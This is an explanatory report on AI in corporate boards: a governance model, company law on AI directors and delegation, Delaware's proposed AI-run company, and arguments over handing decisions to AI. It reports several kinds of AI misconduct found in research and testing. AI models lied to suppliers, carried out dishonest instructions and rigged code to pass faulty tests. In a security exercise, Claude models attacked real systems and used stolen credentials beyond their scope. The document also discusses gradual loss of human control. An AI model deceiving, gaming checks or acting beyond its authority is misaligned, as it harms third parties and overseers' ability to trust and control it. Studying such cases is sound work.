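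With AI, the share of chief executives who lose their jobs falls from 25% to 7%. Before AI, half fail to assess their deal, and half of those are dismissed. With AI, 40% fail, and 17% of those are dismissed. Chief executives are no better off, because lower pay cancels out the extra security.

The company may still gain overall. With these numbers, its expected profit over the model's two periods rises from about $156 million to $164 million, because a more skilled chief executive assesses more deals correctly. The AI's ability to solve problems on its own lowers profit, but only by about $0.6 million. Ferreira and Li chose these values to illustrate the model, not to match real companies, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

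The prediction changes if AI can also find deals. At first, the company has to pay a larger bonus to stop the chief executive from secretly leaving the search to the AI. The larger bonus makes asking a tough board more attractive, so monitoring rises. But once the AI is good enough at finding deals, the company stops paying for the search, and both the bonus and monitoring fall to zero.

### Why giving the board AI only partly helps

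AI can make the board a better adviser, for example by doing some of the board's routine compliance work. If this raises the value of the board's help from 60% to 75%, as in the last column, the chief executive has more reason to ask for it and the board can be tougher. But the chief executive can still use AI instead, and the bonus is still only $2.8 million. At that bonus, the board's help would have to be worth 116% to bring the chance of a tough board back to 50%, which is impossible.

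Ferreira and Li find that monitoring recovers only if progress in AI strongly favours the board. If the board's AI keeps the same lead over the chief executive's, monitoring still falls, because better AI keeps lowering the bonus.

In the model, AI that helps the board investigate the chief executive makes no difference. The company is already set up so that the chief executive reveals every problem they cannot solve, which leaves nothing for the AI to discover. The AI would make a difference if the board could prove that the chief executive had hidden a problem and the contract set a penalty for hiding it. Ferreira and Li rule this out because strategic problems are too complex to specify in a contract beforehand.

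### How realistic are the assumptions?

The assumption that the board cannot see the chief executive's use of AI is plausible if the chief executive uses a personal account on a phone. A company could log the use of its own systems, but if directors can read the log, chief executives might switch to personal accounts. Most chief executives say they would be comfortable telling the board that AI influenced a recommendation, but that is much easier than admitting that they could not assess the deal themselves.

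The board must also give better advice than the AI. In the example, it does so until the AI can solve 60% of the problems that the chief executive cannot. Beyond that point, the chief executive stops asking the board for advice, and the board no longer learns which chief executives are struggling. Most chief executives in Dataiku's survey already thought AI could advise at least as well as a board member. If they are right about the hardest decisions, AI could displace the board more than the model suggests.

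The chief executive in the main model can check their own assessment but has no time left to check the AI's. With more time, they could ask the AI first and go to the board only when the AI failed. The AI would then replace some of the board's advice instead of just competing with it.

A large enough severance payment would remove the problem, because a chief executive who loses nothing by being dismissed can safely ask for help. Ferreira and Li assume that severance is capped, citing US tax penalties that in effect limit it to three times base salary. The model therefore fits best where the job is worth much more to the chief executive than the severance, such as when dismissal would end their career.

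For large deals, the model's weakest assumption may be that the chief executive can go ahead without telling the board. A major acquisition normally needs the board's approval, so the directors will hear about it. But they may not learn that the chief executive couldn't assess the deal and that the analysis came from an AI. The model better fits problems a chief executive can settle alone, such as whether to drop a product or replace a division head.

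Ferreira and Li cite an experiment in which AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. This gives their model some support, but the participants weren't trying to keep their jobs. They may simply have believed the AI, and a friendlier board would not make someone who believes the AI ask for help.

### Does AI narrow the gap between boards and management?

In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) expect AI to narrow the information gap between directors and management. Boards mostly depend on what executives choose to show them. With AI, directors could search company records themselves, compare the results with competitors' and come to meetings with better questions. Larcker and colleagues expect this to make boards more proactive, but also to require substantially more preparation time from directors.

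This argument and Ferreira and Li's model concern different kinds of information. AI can help a director find a rise in customer complaints that management left out of the board papers, because the complaints are in the company's records. It is much less able to find a deal the chief executive has considered but not written down, or a doubt the chief executive has shared only with a private chatbot. AI could therefore leave directors better informed about the company's operations but less able to judge its chief executive.

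Managers will also benefit from AI, according to Larcker and colleagues, because they will have "a real-time board member by their side" that can find the weaknesses in a proposal before the directors see it. This may improve the proposal, but it can also make it harder for directors to tell how well the manager understands it. Ferreira and Li mention another model, by Chen and Han, in which more detailed information gives a biased chief executive more room to make biased decisions.

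Neither side has yet measured the effect on boards. According to a survey that Ferreira and Li cite, AI adoption by top executives grew by more than 50% in 2025, so companies should soon differ enough to study. A simple comparison of companies with and without AI would be misleading, because AI may also make the whole workforce more productive, which may itself change the board. Researchers would need cases in which the chief executive's use of AI changed for reasons unrelated to the rest of the company. They could then check whether the board became less independent and dismissed fewer chief executives, as the model predicts.

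## What does company law allow?

Company law lets boards take advice from AI and leave many decisions to it, but an AI generally cannot be a director. In Delaware and Germany, every director must be human. In the UK only one has to be, but the others must be legal persons, meaning people or organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties of their own. An AI is not a legal person. Directors who delegate decisions to AI must oversee it.

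Delaware's rules matter well beyond the state because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

### When can directors rely on AI's advice?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on anyone else, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

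The section doesn't mention AI, and an AI isn't a "person". Whether it protects directors therefore probably depends on how the AI's analysis reached them. The answers below follow from the wording of the statute, not from court rulings:

| How the analysis reaches the directors | Does section 141(e) protect them? |
|---|---|
| The finance director checks an AI forecast and presents it in a report | Very likely, because an officer presented it |
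| A consulting firm presents analysis it produced with AI | Probably, if the firm knows the subject and the company chose it carefully |
| The company's AI sends its analysis straight to the directors | Unclear, because the analysis may be neither a company record nor a report from a person |
| A director asks a public chatbot at home | Probably not, because nobody presented the answer and the company didn't choose the chatbot |

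On the last case, Larcker and colleagues say that boards and their lawyers will have to work out how a board can rely on one director's own AI analysis, and that the effect on directors' legal duties is unknown. The weakest protection may therefore apply to a very common practice, since most of the Norwegian directors who named their AI tools used public ones.

Directors without this protection are not automatically liable. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, and they intervene for carelessness only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person would do. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. A Delaware director who trusts a chatbot too much would therefore rarely have to pay damages personally.

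The UK's *Companies Act 2006* regulates directors' use of advice through their general duties. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, and section 173 requires independent judgment. A director can take advice and still meet section 173, but one who signs whatever the AI recommends probably doesn't, even if the AI's role is officially advisory. Section 173 is therefore one of the few rules under which real authority matters as well as formal authority.

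### Can an AI be a director?

| Type of company | Who must be human | Can an AI be a director? | Can another company be a director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every director | No | No |
| German stock corporation | Every member of the management board | No | No |
| UK company | At least one director | Almost certainly not | Yes, for now |

Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, each director must be "a natural person", meaning a human being. Section 141(c) requires board committees to consist of directors, so an AI can't be a voting member of a committee that uses the board's powers either. A motion normally passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. If six directors split 3–3 over an acquisition and an AI casts a tie-breaking vote, the motion still fails legally, and the company may buy a business without its board's approval.

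German stock corporations have a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors it. Section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity on the management board, which excludes AI systems. Similar rules apply to the supervisory board and to the directors of smaller private companies. Kazakhstan's regulator raised much the same objection to SKAI.

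#### Could a UK company add an AI to its board?

UK law doesn't allow an AI to be a company director, because an AI isn't a legal person. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only that "at least one director" be a natural person, and a board of six people and an AI would meet that requirement. But the official note on the section explains that the other directors can be any legal person, such as a company or firm.

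The registration rules also suggest that an AI cannot be a director. A UK company must give the registrar a human director's date of birth, nationality and home address, or a corporate director's legal form and principal office. An AI has none of these. The company must also state that the new director has consented to act. A UK company could call an AI a director in its publicity, but the AI's vote would almost certainly have no legal effect.

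A company could instead appoint another company as a director and let an AI make that second company's decisions. If the second company were also British, it would need a human director of its own, who would owe it the usual duties. A foreign company that needed no human directors or managers would avoid this requirement. Delaware is considering a type of company that might qualify, and under current UK law such a company could perhaps join a British board alongside one human.

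Parliament has already passed a rule, section 156A, that could block this route. It would make appointing any director who isn't a natural person void, and an offence, unless regulations allowed an exception. The government has brought it into force only "for specified purposes", so it doesn't yet generally apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* describes the timing of the restrictions on corporate directors as unclear.

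### Sharing a decision without a seat on the board

A company can give an AI part of a decision without making it a director. For example, a UK company's articles could forbid any acquisition above £50 million unless its AI approves. Section 173 allows directors to act "in a way authorised by the company's constitution", so they would not breach the duty of independent judgment by respecting the veto. Directors who habitually follow an AI informally lack this protection, so they may be safer on this point if the articles give the AI its power.

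The directors' other duties would still apply, including the section 172 duty to act in the way they believe in good faith will promote the company's success. If a software fault made the AI reject every deal, they would have to get the fault fixed or ask the shareholders to change the articles. A rule that forced the directors to approve whatever the AI chose would be much riskier than one giving it a veto, because they might have to spend the company's money on a deal they thought harmful.

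In Delaware, section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons". An AI doesn't fit those words, but a charter might be able to limit the board's powers by requiring the AI's approval for large deals. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause. It would be harder to justify in Germany, where the management board must run the company "on its own responsibility". German by-laws can't even let some members of the management board overrule the majority.

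Delaware also allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. A company that wanted its AI to control 30% of the board's votes could give those votes to one human director, on the understanding that the director would vote as the AI recommended. The votes would be valid, but directors owe their duties personally, so a promise always to follow the AI could breach those duties.

### What can a board delegate?

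Company law often allows AI to act with full autonomy below board level. Delaware requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so directors don't have to make every decision themselves. A board could let executives use an AI purchasing agent, as long as the directors set its spending limits and monitor the results.

Calling an AI a chief executive adds little to its legal power. Section 142 doesn't expressly require officers to be human, but it refers to an officeholder as a "person", and a company needs officers who can sign its documents. An "AI chief executive" is probably best understood as software that acts under the authority of human officers.

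Some decisions have to stay with the board. In Delaware, even a committee of directors can't change the bylaws or approve a merger that the law requires the company to put to its shareholders. If the board can't delegate these decisions to some of its own members, it can hardly delegate them to software. The limit is less clear for other major decisions, such as buying a small rival for cash. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors may not delegate duties at the heart of managing the company, but held that a board doesn't give up its authority just by making a decision that limits its freedom later. A board could safely approve an AI's purchasing limits, but not let an AI set the company's whole strategy.

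#### Oversight after delegation

Delaware's main rule on oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996 and later decisions. Directors breach their duty if they make no real effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, or if they have one and knowingly ignore it. Courts treat this as disloyalty, so a company's charter can't exempt directors from liability for it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an ice-cream maker's products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court let a shareholder's case go ahead because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

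The same reasoning would apply to an AI that controls something essential, such as safety checks at a chemical plant. The directors would need reports of serious failures and someone with the power to stop the system, but they wouldn't need to understand every calculation. Such claims are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor supervision.

English courts have reached a similar view. After Nick Leeson's hidden trading losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of its senior managers from serving as directors, holding that directors may delegate but must still supervise. Managers had given Leeson too much freedom because he appeared to be making large profits, though they didn't understand how. A board that watches only the profits of its AI purchasing agent could make the same mistake.

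Better monitoring can also create legal risk. Larcker and colleagues note that a board can normally rely on management unless there are red flags, and they expect AI to produce many of them. Suppose an AI sends the audit committee 500 warnings a month, and one of them correctly identifies a fraud. A shareholder could later use that warning as evidence that the directors knew about it. Boards will need a defensible way to decide which warnings to read.

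The decision to adopt AI is also part of the board's responsibility for strategy, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even where a technology chief or an ethics committee handles the details. The article describes the old duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover AI but rarely enforced. Employees who lose their jobs to AI have especially little chance of using it.

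### EU rules on automated decisions about people

The EU restricts some automated decisions, regardless of who in the company has the right to make them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan or a job application. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

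A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court's test was therefore what had actually determined the outcome, much like the test for directors under section 173.

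Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. High-risk uses include hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules can cover an AI that only advises, such as one that ranks job applicants for a manager.

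The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most strategic decisions fall outside both articles because they concern companies and markets rather than particular people. An AI could choose a takeover target or recommend entering India without deciding anything about an identified individual. Even closing a factory with 500 workers is normally a decision about the factory, though an AI that then chose which workers to keep would be making decisions about individuals. The rules do cover some board decisions. An AI that ranks candidates for chief executive is helping to recruit someone,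 however senior the job. An AI whose scores automatically set executives' bonuses could fall under both laws.

### Proposals to change the law

Petrin argues that AI will eventually end the corporate board. Companies have boards with several members partly because groups can make better decisions than individuals. Petrin expects one system to replace all the directors once AI offers the benefits of group decisions with greater speed and quality. Critics think people will always be needed for judgment work, but Petrin finds permanent human superiority less plausible than machines that can do every task better.

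This prediction about what AI will be able to do doesn't establish that the law should allow it. Petrin's post describes possible developments without recommending them, and calls for reforms that would both enable AI management and protect society from it. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, calls for a separate "algorithmic law" for AI managers, arguing that people and machines are too different to share the same rules. Romanova also says existing AI managers operate practically in a legal vacuum. That is overstated, because ordinary law still applies to the companies that use them and to those companies' directors.

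A more modest reform would let companies serve as directors. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) describes a proposal for "board service providers", firms that a company would hire to sit on its board or, preferably, to be its board. The proposal wasn't about AI, but if a provider used AI to make decisions, shareholders would have a firm with money and a reputation to hold responsible.

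#### Companies without people in charge

Some lawyers think an AI could already run a company through a loophole. The law professor Shawn Bayern described how a founder could set up a limited liability company (LLC), write an agreement that makes the company follow a piece of software, and then leave. The company would have no human members, and the software would in effect control its property and contracts. Whether this works is disputed, partly because many US states dissolve an LLC that goes without members for a certain period. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because the process has "human touches".

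Delaware is now working on a legal version. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a test of AI agents in corporate governance after state legislators passed a resolution on the subject. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe the result, an "artificial intelligence company" or AIC:

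- An AI agent would manage its daily affairs, and the company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
- It would have a single member, either a person or an organisation, who would have to give it enough capital.
- It would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is part of a temporary test.
- A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which companies could take part, and officials could suspend them.
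- Banking would be off limits, and the programme would end after 30 months.

An AIC would have full autonomy over its daily business, but creating one would not put AI on the boards of ordinary corporations. An AIC's member could be an organisation, so a large company could presumably own one and let it run a small business such as a chain of vending machines.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will appear anyway, and that without legal recognition they will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. This is a reasonable argument for a trial, although operators who want to avoid the courts may not join one. Both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez's state, gets about a third of its revenue from corporate taxes and fees.

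As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the legislature. Quinn reports that, under the bill, Delaware's freedom of information law would not apply to many of the records AICs give regulators. This exemption would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the trial had gone well, which would weaken the trial.

#### Who would pay for the harm?

The strongest objections concern liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has demanded documents about the plan and warned that Congress might restrict such schemes. The law professor Andrew Baker called the proposed protection for owners too generous.

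If an AIC with $1 million in capital caused $5 million of damage, the victims could take the $1 million but would normally get nothing from the member. The member would lose this protection for failing to fund the company adequately, for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for allowing activities that the member knew or should have known were outside the company's stated purpose.

Ordinary companies also protect their owners from the company's debts, but their victims can often sue the manager who personally deceived or injured them. An AIC may have no such person, and the exceptions may not help its victims. In Andon Labs' simulated businesses, AI models lied to suppliers without anyone telling them to. If an AIC did this, its owner could say that they had neither committed fraud nor broken the law wilfully. Requiring insurance, or enough capital to cover likely harm, would help, but regulators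 would have to estimate that harm before AICs had much of a record.

Petrin suggests that once AI takes over management completely, companies and their shareholders may sue its developers under something like product liability, the law on defective products. This would work best for clear malfunctions, such as software that pays the same invoice twice. It would be much harder to apply to a failed merger, because a sound decision can turn out badly. Developers would probably limit their liability by contract or charge heavily for the risk.

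### Could failing to use AI become a breach of duty?

Zhao proposes a duty for boards to use AI to suggest options and to disclose how they responded to those suggestions. Zhao argues that prudent directors should make informed decisions, and that AI can help them understand more information and compare more options.

Courts could move in this direction without a new law. Section 174 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to show the care of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and skill expected in the role. If nearly all directors came to use AI to check board papers, a court might expect it of every director. Courts can also require a precaution before it becomes common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case outside company law, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with weather warnings by radio. The court held the owner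 liable even though tugboats didn't generally carry radios.

But a radio clearly helped a captain to avoid storms, and the evidence that AI improves board decisions is much weaker. A director could reasonably refuse to consult an AI about a merger. Missing a lawsuit mentioned on page 900 of the seller's documents would be harder to defend if a cheap AI search would have found it. A claim over the missed lawsuit is therefore more likely to come first than a claim over the refusal to consult an AI. It would be more likely to succeed in the UK than in Delaware, where directors have more protection against claims of carelessness. The company would also have to show that the directors would have acted differently if they had known about the lawsuit.

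Zhao's disclosure rule, like minutes that record an AI's warnings, could give directors a reason to follow the AI just to protect themselves. Cautious directors might then treat the duty to consult AI as a duty to obey it, which would conflict with their duty of independent judgment.

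## What are the reasons for and against handing decisions to AI?

People who favour handing decisions to AI argue that it can read more than directors can, has no career to protect and works fast, and that competitors will use it anyway. Most of these are better reasons to use AI as an adviser than to let it make decisions. Most of the reasons against delegation become stronger as the AI gains authority. Better AI could remove some of them, such as reckless behaviour, but not others, such as the lack of anyone accountable for a decision.

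### AI can read what part-time directors cannot

Directors have little time and get most of their information about the company from executives. INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance* describes board papers that arrive just before the meeting, are written for experts, and may overstate successes and hide failures. An AI can read all the underlying records. If good decisions depend on knowing the facts, it should therefore decide better than directors who have read very little.

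AI can read far more of a company's documents than a director can. A director who reads for 125 hours a year at 40 pages an hour reads 5,000 pages. If each of a company's 10,000 employees writes one page per working day, the company produces about 2.5 million pages a year, so the director reads about 0.2% of them.

This is a strong argument for using AI as an adviser, but it doesn't support joint decisions or full autonomy, because the AI can report what it finds and leave the choice to the directors. The case for giving the AI a vote also requires that it weigh the findings better than directors who have heard them. INSEAD Knowledge concludes only that AI will make directors more effective.

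An AI that reads everything can also pick up management's slant. If ten sales managers all write hopeful reports, an AI that reads all ten may only become more confident. It will learn more from records that nobody wrote to impress the board, such as refunds and customer complaints. Larcker and colleagues add that AI doesn't always indicate when it lacks an answer, and may use available data even if it doesn't fit the question.

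### AI has no career or friendships to protect

A director may go easy on a chief executive who is a friend, or who helped the director get the job. An AI has no friendships on the board and no need to be reappointed, so it should be more likely to oppose a bad proposal. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers board meetings, told Birchall that AI "removes emotion, stress, and bias" and can challenge a director who ignores the facts.

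The argument applies most to joint decisions, because an AI with a veto could stop a deal that directors privately doubt but don't want to vote against. An AI that only advises may achieve nearly as much, because a director can say "the AI raised a concern about the debt" without seeming to attack the chief executive.

However, a career gives people a reason to refuse dishonest instructions. A finance director may decline to falsify the accounts for fear of losing a professional licence, which an AI doesn't have. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people and AI respond to dishonest instructions. They paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else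 to report the rolls. Another 975 acted as human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. The AI agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. AI agents carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

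Reminding the AI that dishonesty is wrong did little to stop three of the four models from misreporting rolls in the die task. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A company that relied on a general ethics statement might get little protection, and a specific ban helps only if somebody foresees the offence. These models are old, and current ones may refuse more often. The human agents also had little to gain from complying, since only a few cents were at stake.

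An AI's independence also depends on who controls its instructions. A chief executive has to persuade other people to remove an independent director, but may be able to change an AI's instructions in an afternoon. A board that wants an independent AI has to keep management from configuring it.

### AI is fast and consistent

AI can decide in seconds at any hour and apply one standard to thousands of cases. A company may do better to let it decide where delay is expensive or uneven treatment is unfair. This is almost entirely an argument for full autonomy, because a decision that needs a person's approval has to wait until that person gives it.

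Speed matters little for most board decisions. An acquisition takes months of negotiation and regulatory review, so saving two days of deliberation gains almost nothing. A cyberattack needs a faster response, but the board can authorise an AI in advance to do a few specific things, such as disconnecting an infected network.

AI may be less consistent than it seems, because its behaviour depends on what it has just read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They had instructions not to rig their code to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% rigged their code anyway, compared with 94% of agents working in teams who saw that an automatic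 check had accepted a teammate's rigged code.

The model and the rule were the same in both cases. An AI that approves expenses strictly in January could similarly become lenient by June because its records now include a few doubtful claims that somebody let through. Consistency can also do harm. An AI that misunderstands a discount rule could get 10,000 orders wrong before anyone notices, whereas a manager who makes the same mistake may get only a dozen wrong.

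### Rivals that delegate may force others to follow

Suppose two supermarkets each spend $95 for every $100 of sales. One hands purchasing and pricing to an AI and cuts its costs by 3%, to $92.15. It can now charge $97.15 for the same goods and keep its old profit of $5. If the other matches that price, its profit falls to $2.15. Unless the second supermarket also delegates, it will lose customers to the cheaper shop or investors to the more profitable company.

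This is the strongest practical argument for full autonomy in routine decisions, if the AI does cut costs. It applies much less to boards, because a company makes few major decisions and directors' time is a tiny part of its costs. AI has also done poorly so far at running real businesses, and a rival that delegates too early may lose money. A board could reasonably wait and learn from the rival's results.

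#### How control could shift without anyone choosing it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument about competition from companies to society as a whole. They call the process "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to a sudden takeover by AI. The argument has six steps:

1. People live within large systems, such as the economy and the state, which shape their future and which they can influence.
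2. These systems serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others. For example, companies that replace people with AI can use their growing wealth to lobby for laws that favour them.
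6. If this continues, people could permanently lose control of their future.

A company could hand decisions to AI through a series of changes that might each be sensible on its own, without any AI seeking power or the board voting for the handover. It might first let an AI draft its budget. Executives might then stop editing the drafts because their edits rarely improve them, and the company might later drop the approval step because a competitor has done so.

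One argument against handing decisions to AI is that competitive pressure gives each company a reason to delegate, but the combined result may be terrible. A board that accepts this argument still faces a dilemma, because refusing to delegate could ruin the company without changing what other companies do.

#### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own companies run by AI. Competition may push owners to let AI earn money without supervision, but not to give it the money. Shareholders in a company run entirely by AI would still receive its profits, and governments could tax anything the AI earned for itself. The more likely danger is therefore that a small group of owners and officials becomes very powerful while most people lose influence. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose control, but employees who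 own no shares could still lose influence.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) responds that everyone else would then depend on how much those few people cared about them. In its model, an AI gains less from dealing with people as it needs them less, until it gains nothing.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) argues that AIs in different countries are unlikely to join forces against people, and that many competing AIs would probably keep one another in check. This would be a strong objection to a theory about an organised takeover, but not to gradual disempowerment, which requires only that companies respond separately to competition, not that AIs cooperate.

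Resistance is a more serious obstacle. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise to resist, so the process could stall or reverse long before the last step. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts this, because if countries and companies can't agree to pause AI development, they should find it even harder to stop one another from using AI.

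Delaware's ban on AI directors slightly limits the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. It applies to all Delaware corporations, so none can gain an advantage over the others by appointing one. However, the ban controls only who formally decides, so boards could still compete by approving whatever their AI recommends.

Delegation also differs from losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. A board can ask whether the company could take back control of a decision within a month. For example, it could probably take back the buying of raw materials if it still employed people who knew how to do it, but probably not if it had dismissed them all and kept its supplier records in a form that only the AI used.

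Some writers think handing control to AI could be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a well-aligned AI (one that reliably pursues what people want) make decisions could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Shareholders are already in a similar position, since most of them never instruct a manager. But they rely on directors, courts and the right to sell their shares, and each of these would have to keep working if AI ran the company.

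For now, boards will probably face milder pressure to hand decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against autonomous AI. If so, boards will first have to get better at taking AI's advice, which they can do without giving up any decisions.

### Nobody can answer in the AI's place

Shareholders and employees need somebody to explain a major decision and to face consequences if it was careless. An AI can produce an explanation, but it can't face consequences such as losing savings or a reputation. Directors who had no part in the decision can't properly explain it, and punishing them for it would seem unfair. So a company shouldn't let AI take decisions that someone ought to answer for.

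The objection applies mainly to full autonomy, but also to joint decisions that an AI settles against the directors' wishes, for example with a casting vote. It hardly applies to advice, because directors who accept advice remain responsible.

The best reply is that people can be held accountable for the decision to delegate. Directors answer for choosing and supervising a chief executive, even though they don't make all of the chief executive's decisions, and the law treats their use of AI in much the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes "A-corps", companies run by AI agents, as a way to deal with liability. Such a company could compensate people it harmed, but compensation is only part of accountability. Employees who lost their jobs may also want to question someone who could have chosen differently.

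#### Does delegation make people less honest?

Holding people responsible for delegation works less well if delegating changes what they ask for. Köbis and colleagues tested this with the same die task. They randomly assigned 597 participants to report ten rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with one of three ways to instruct the machine:

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Share who were honest |
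|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 95% |
| A machine, under exact rules that participants wrote | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that participants chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial that participants set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. This is probably because the dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. A board that would never order executives to mislead customers might similarly tell an AI to maximise sales without asking how it does so.

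The 15% figure makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who chose the setting next to full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main result also held when the researchers measured how much the reports exceeded the true rolls, so this classification can't explain the whole effect.

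Vague instructions may matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence in the die task that they asked AI to cheat more than people. In the tax task, they wanted AI agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%, a small difference. The main experiments did not test the profit dial with human agents, so telling a human chief executive to maximise profit could have a similar effect. A company can reduce the risk by stating what the AI must not do as well as what it should achieve.

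AI that only advises can also encourage dishonesty. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who received AI-written advice to lie reported die rolls 18% higher than people without advice, while AI-written advice to be honest made no difference. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, however, reports that delegating to AI made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

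### Company goals are contested and hard to specify

Before an AI can decide for a company, someone has to give it a goal. People disagree about what that goal should be, and they can't write down every limit they would want the AI to respect. The AI may therefore pursue the wrong goal, or pursue the right one in a way that nobody would accept. This argument applies most strongly to full autonomy, because when AI only advises or shares the decision, people can often reject a result they don't like.

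#### Disagreement about goals

Fast Company's *Boards of directors have critical new responsibilities in the AI era* contrasts two views of business. The economist Milton Friedman held that a company's only responsibility is to maximise shareholders' returns within basic social rules. The management writer Peter Drucker saw the company as a social institution that needs profit to survive but doesn't exist for profit.

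Suppose closing a factory would save $12 million a year and eliminate 500 jobs. An AI can calculate that this saves $24,000 a year per job, and it may predict the effects on the town better than any director. But shareholders who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether the savings justify the job losses.

An AI could easily propose a purpose for a company, and perhaps a thoughtful one, so Fast Company goes too far in concluding that no algorithm can define a company's purpose. But people who disagree with the AI's proposal would have little reason to accept it. They may accept a decision they dislike from directors because shareholders elected those directors and can remove them.

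A lack of agreed goals may not prevent an AI from making ordinary decisions, since human directors lack them too and companies still function. Directors compromise from one case to the next, and an AI could learn from their past compromises. This argument is weaker when circumstances or owners change, because the AI would be applying the previous directors' values. A company may also unknowingly adopt its AI developer's assumptions about matters such as risk.

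#### Incomplete instructions

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents that show what can happen when an AI pursues a task too narrowly. Testers had asked Claude models to find hidden information on a target machine in a security exercise. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

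- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that it could attack anyway, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and almost never questioned this.
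- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real but drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, though in most reruns it carried on.
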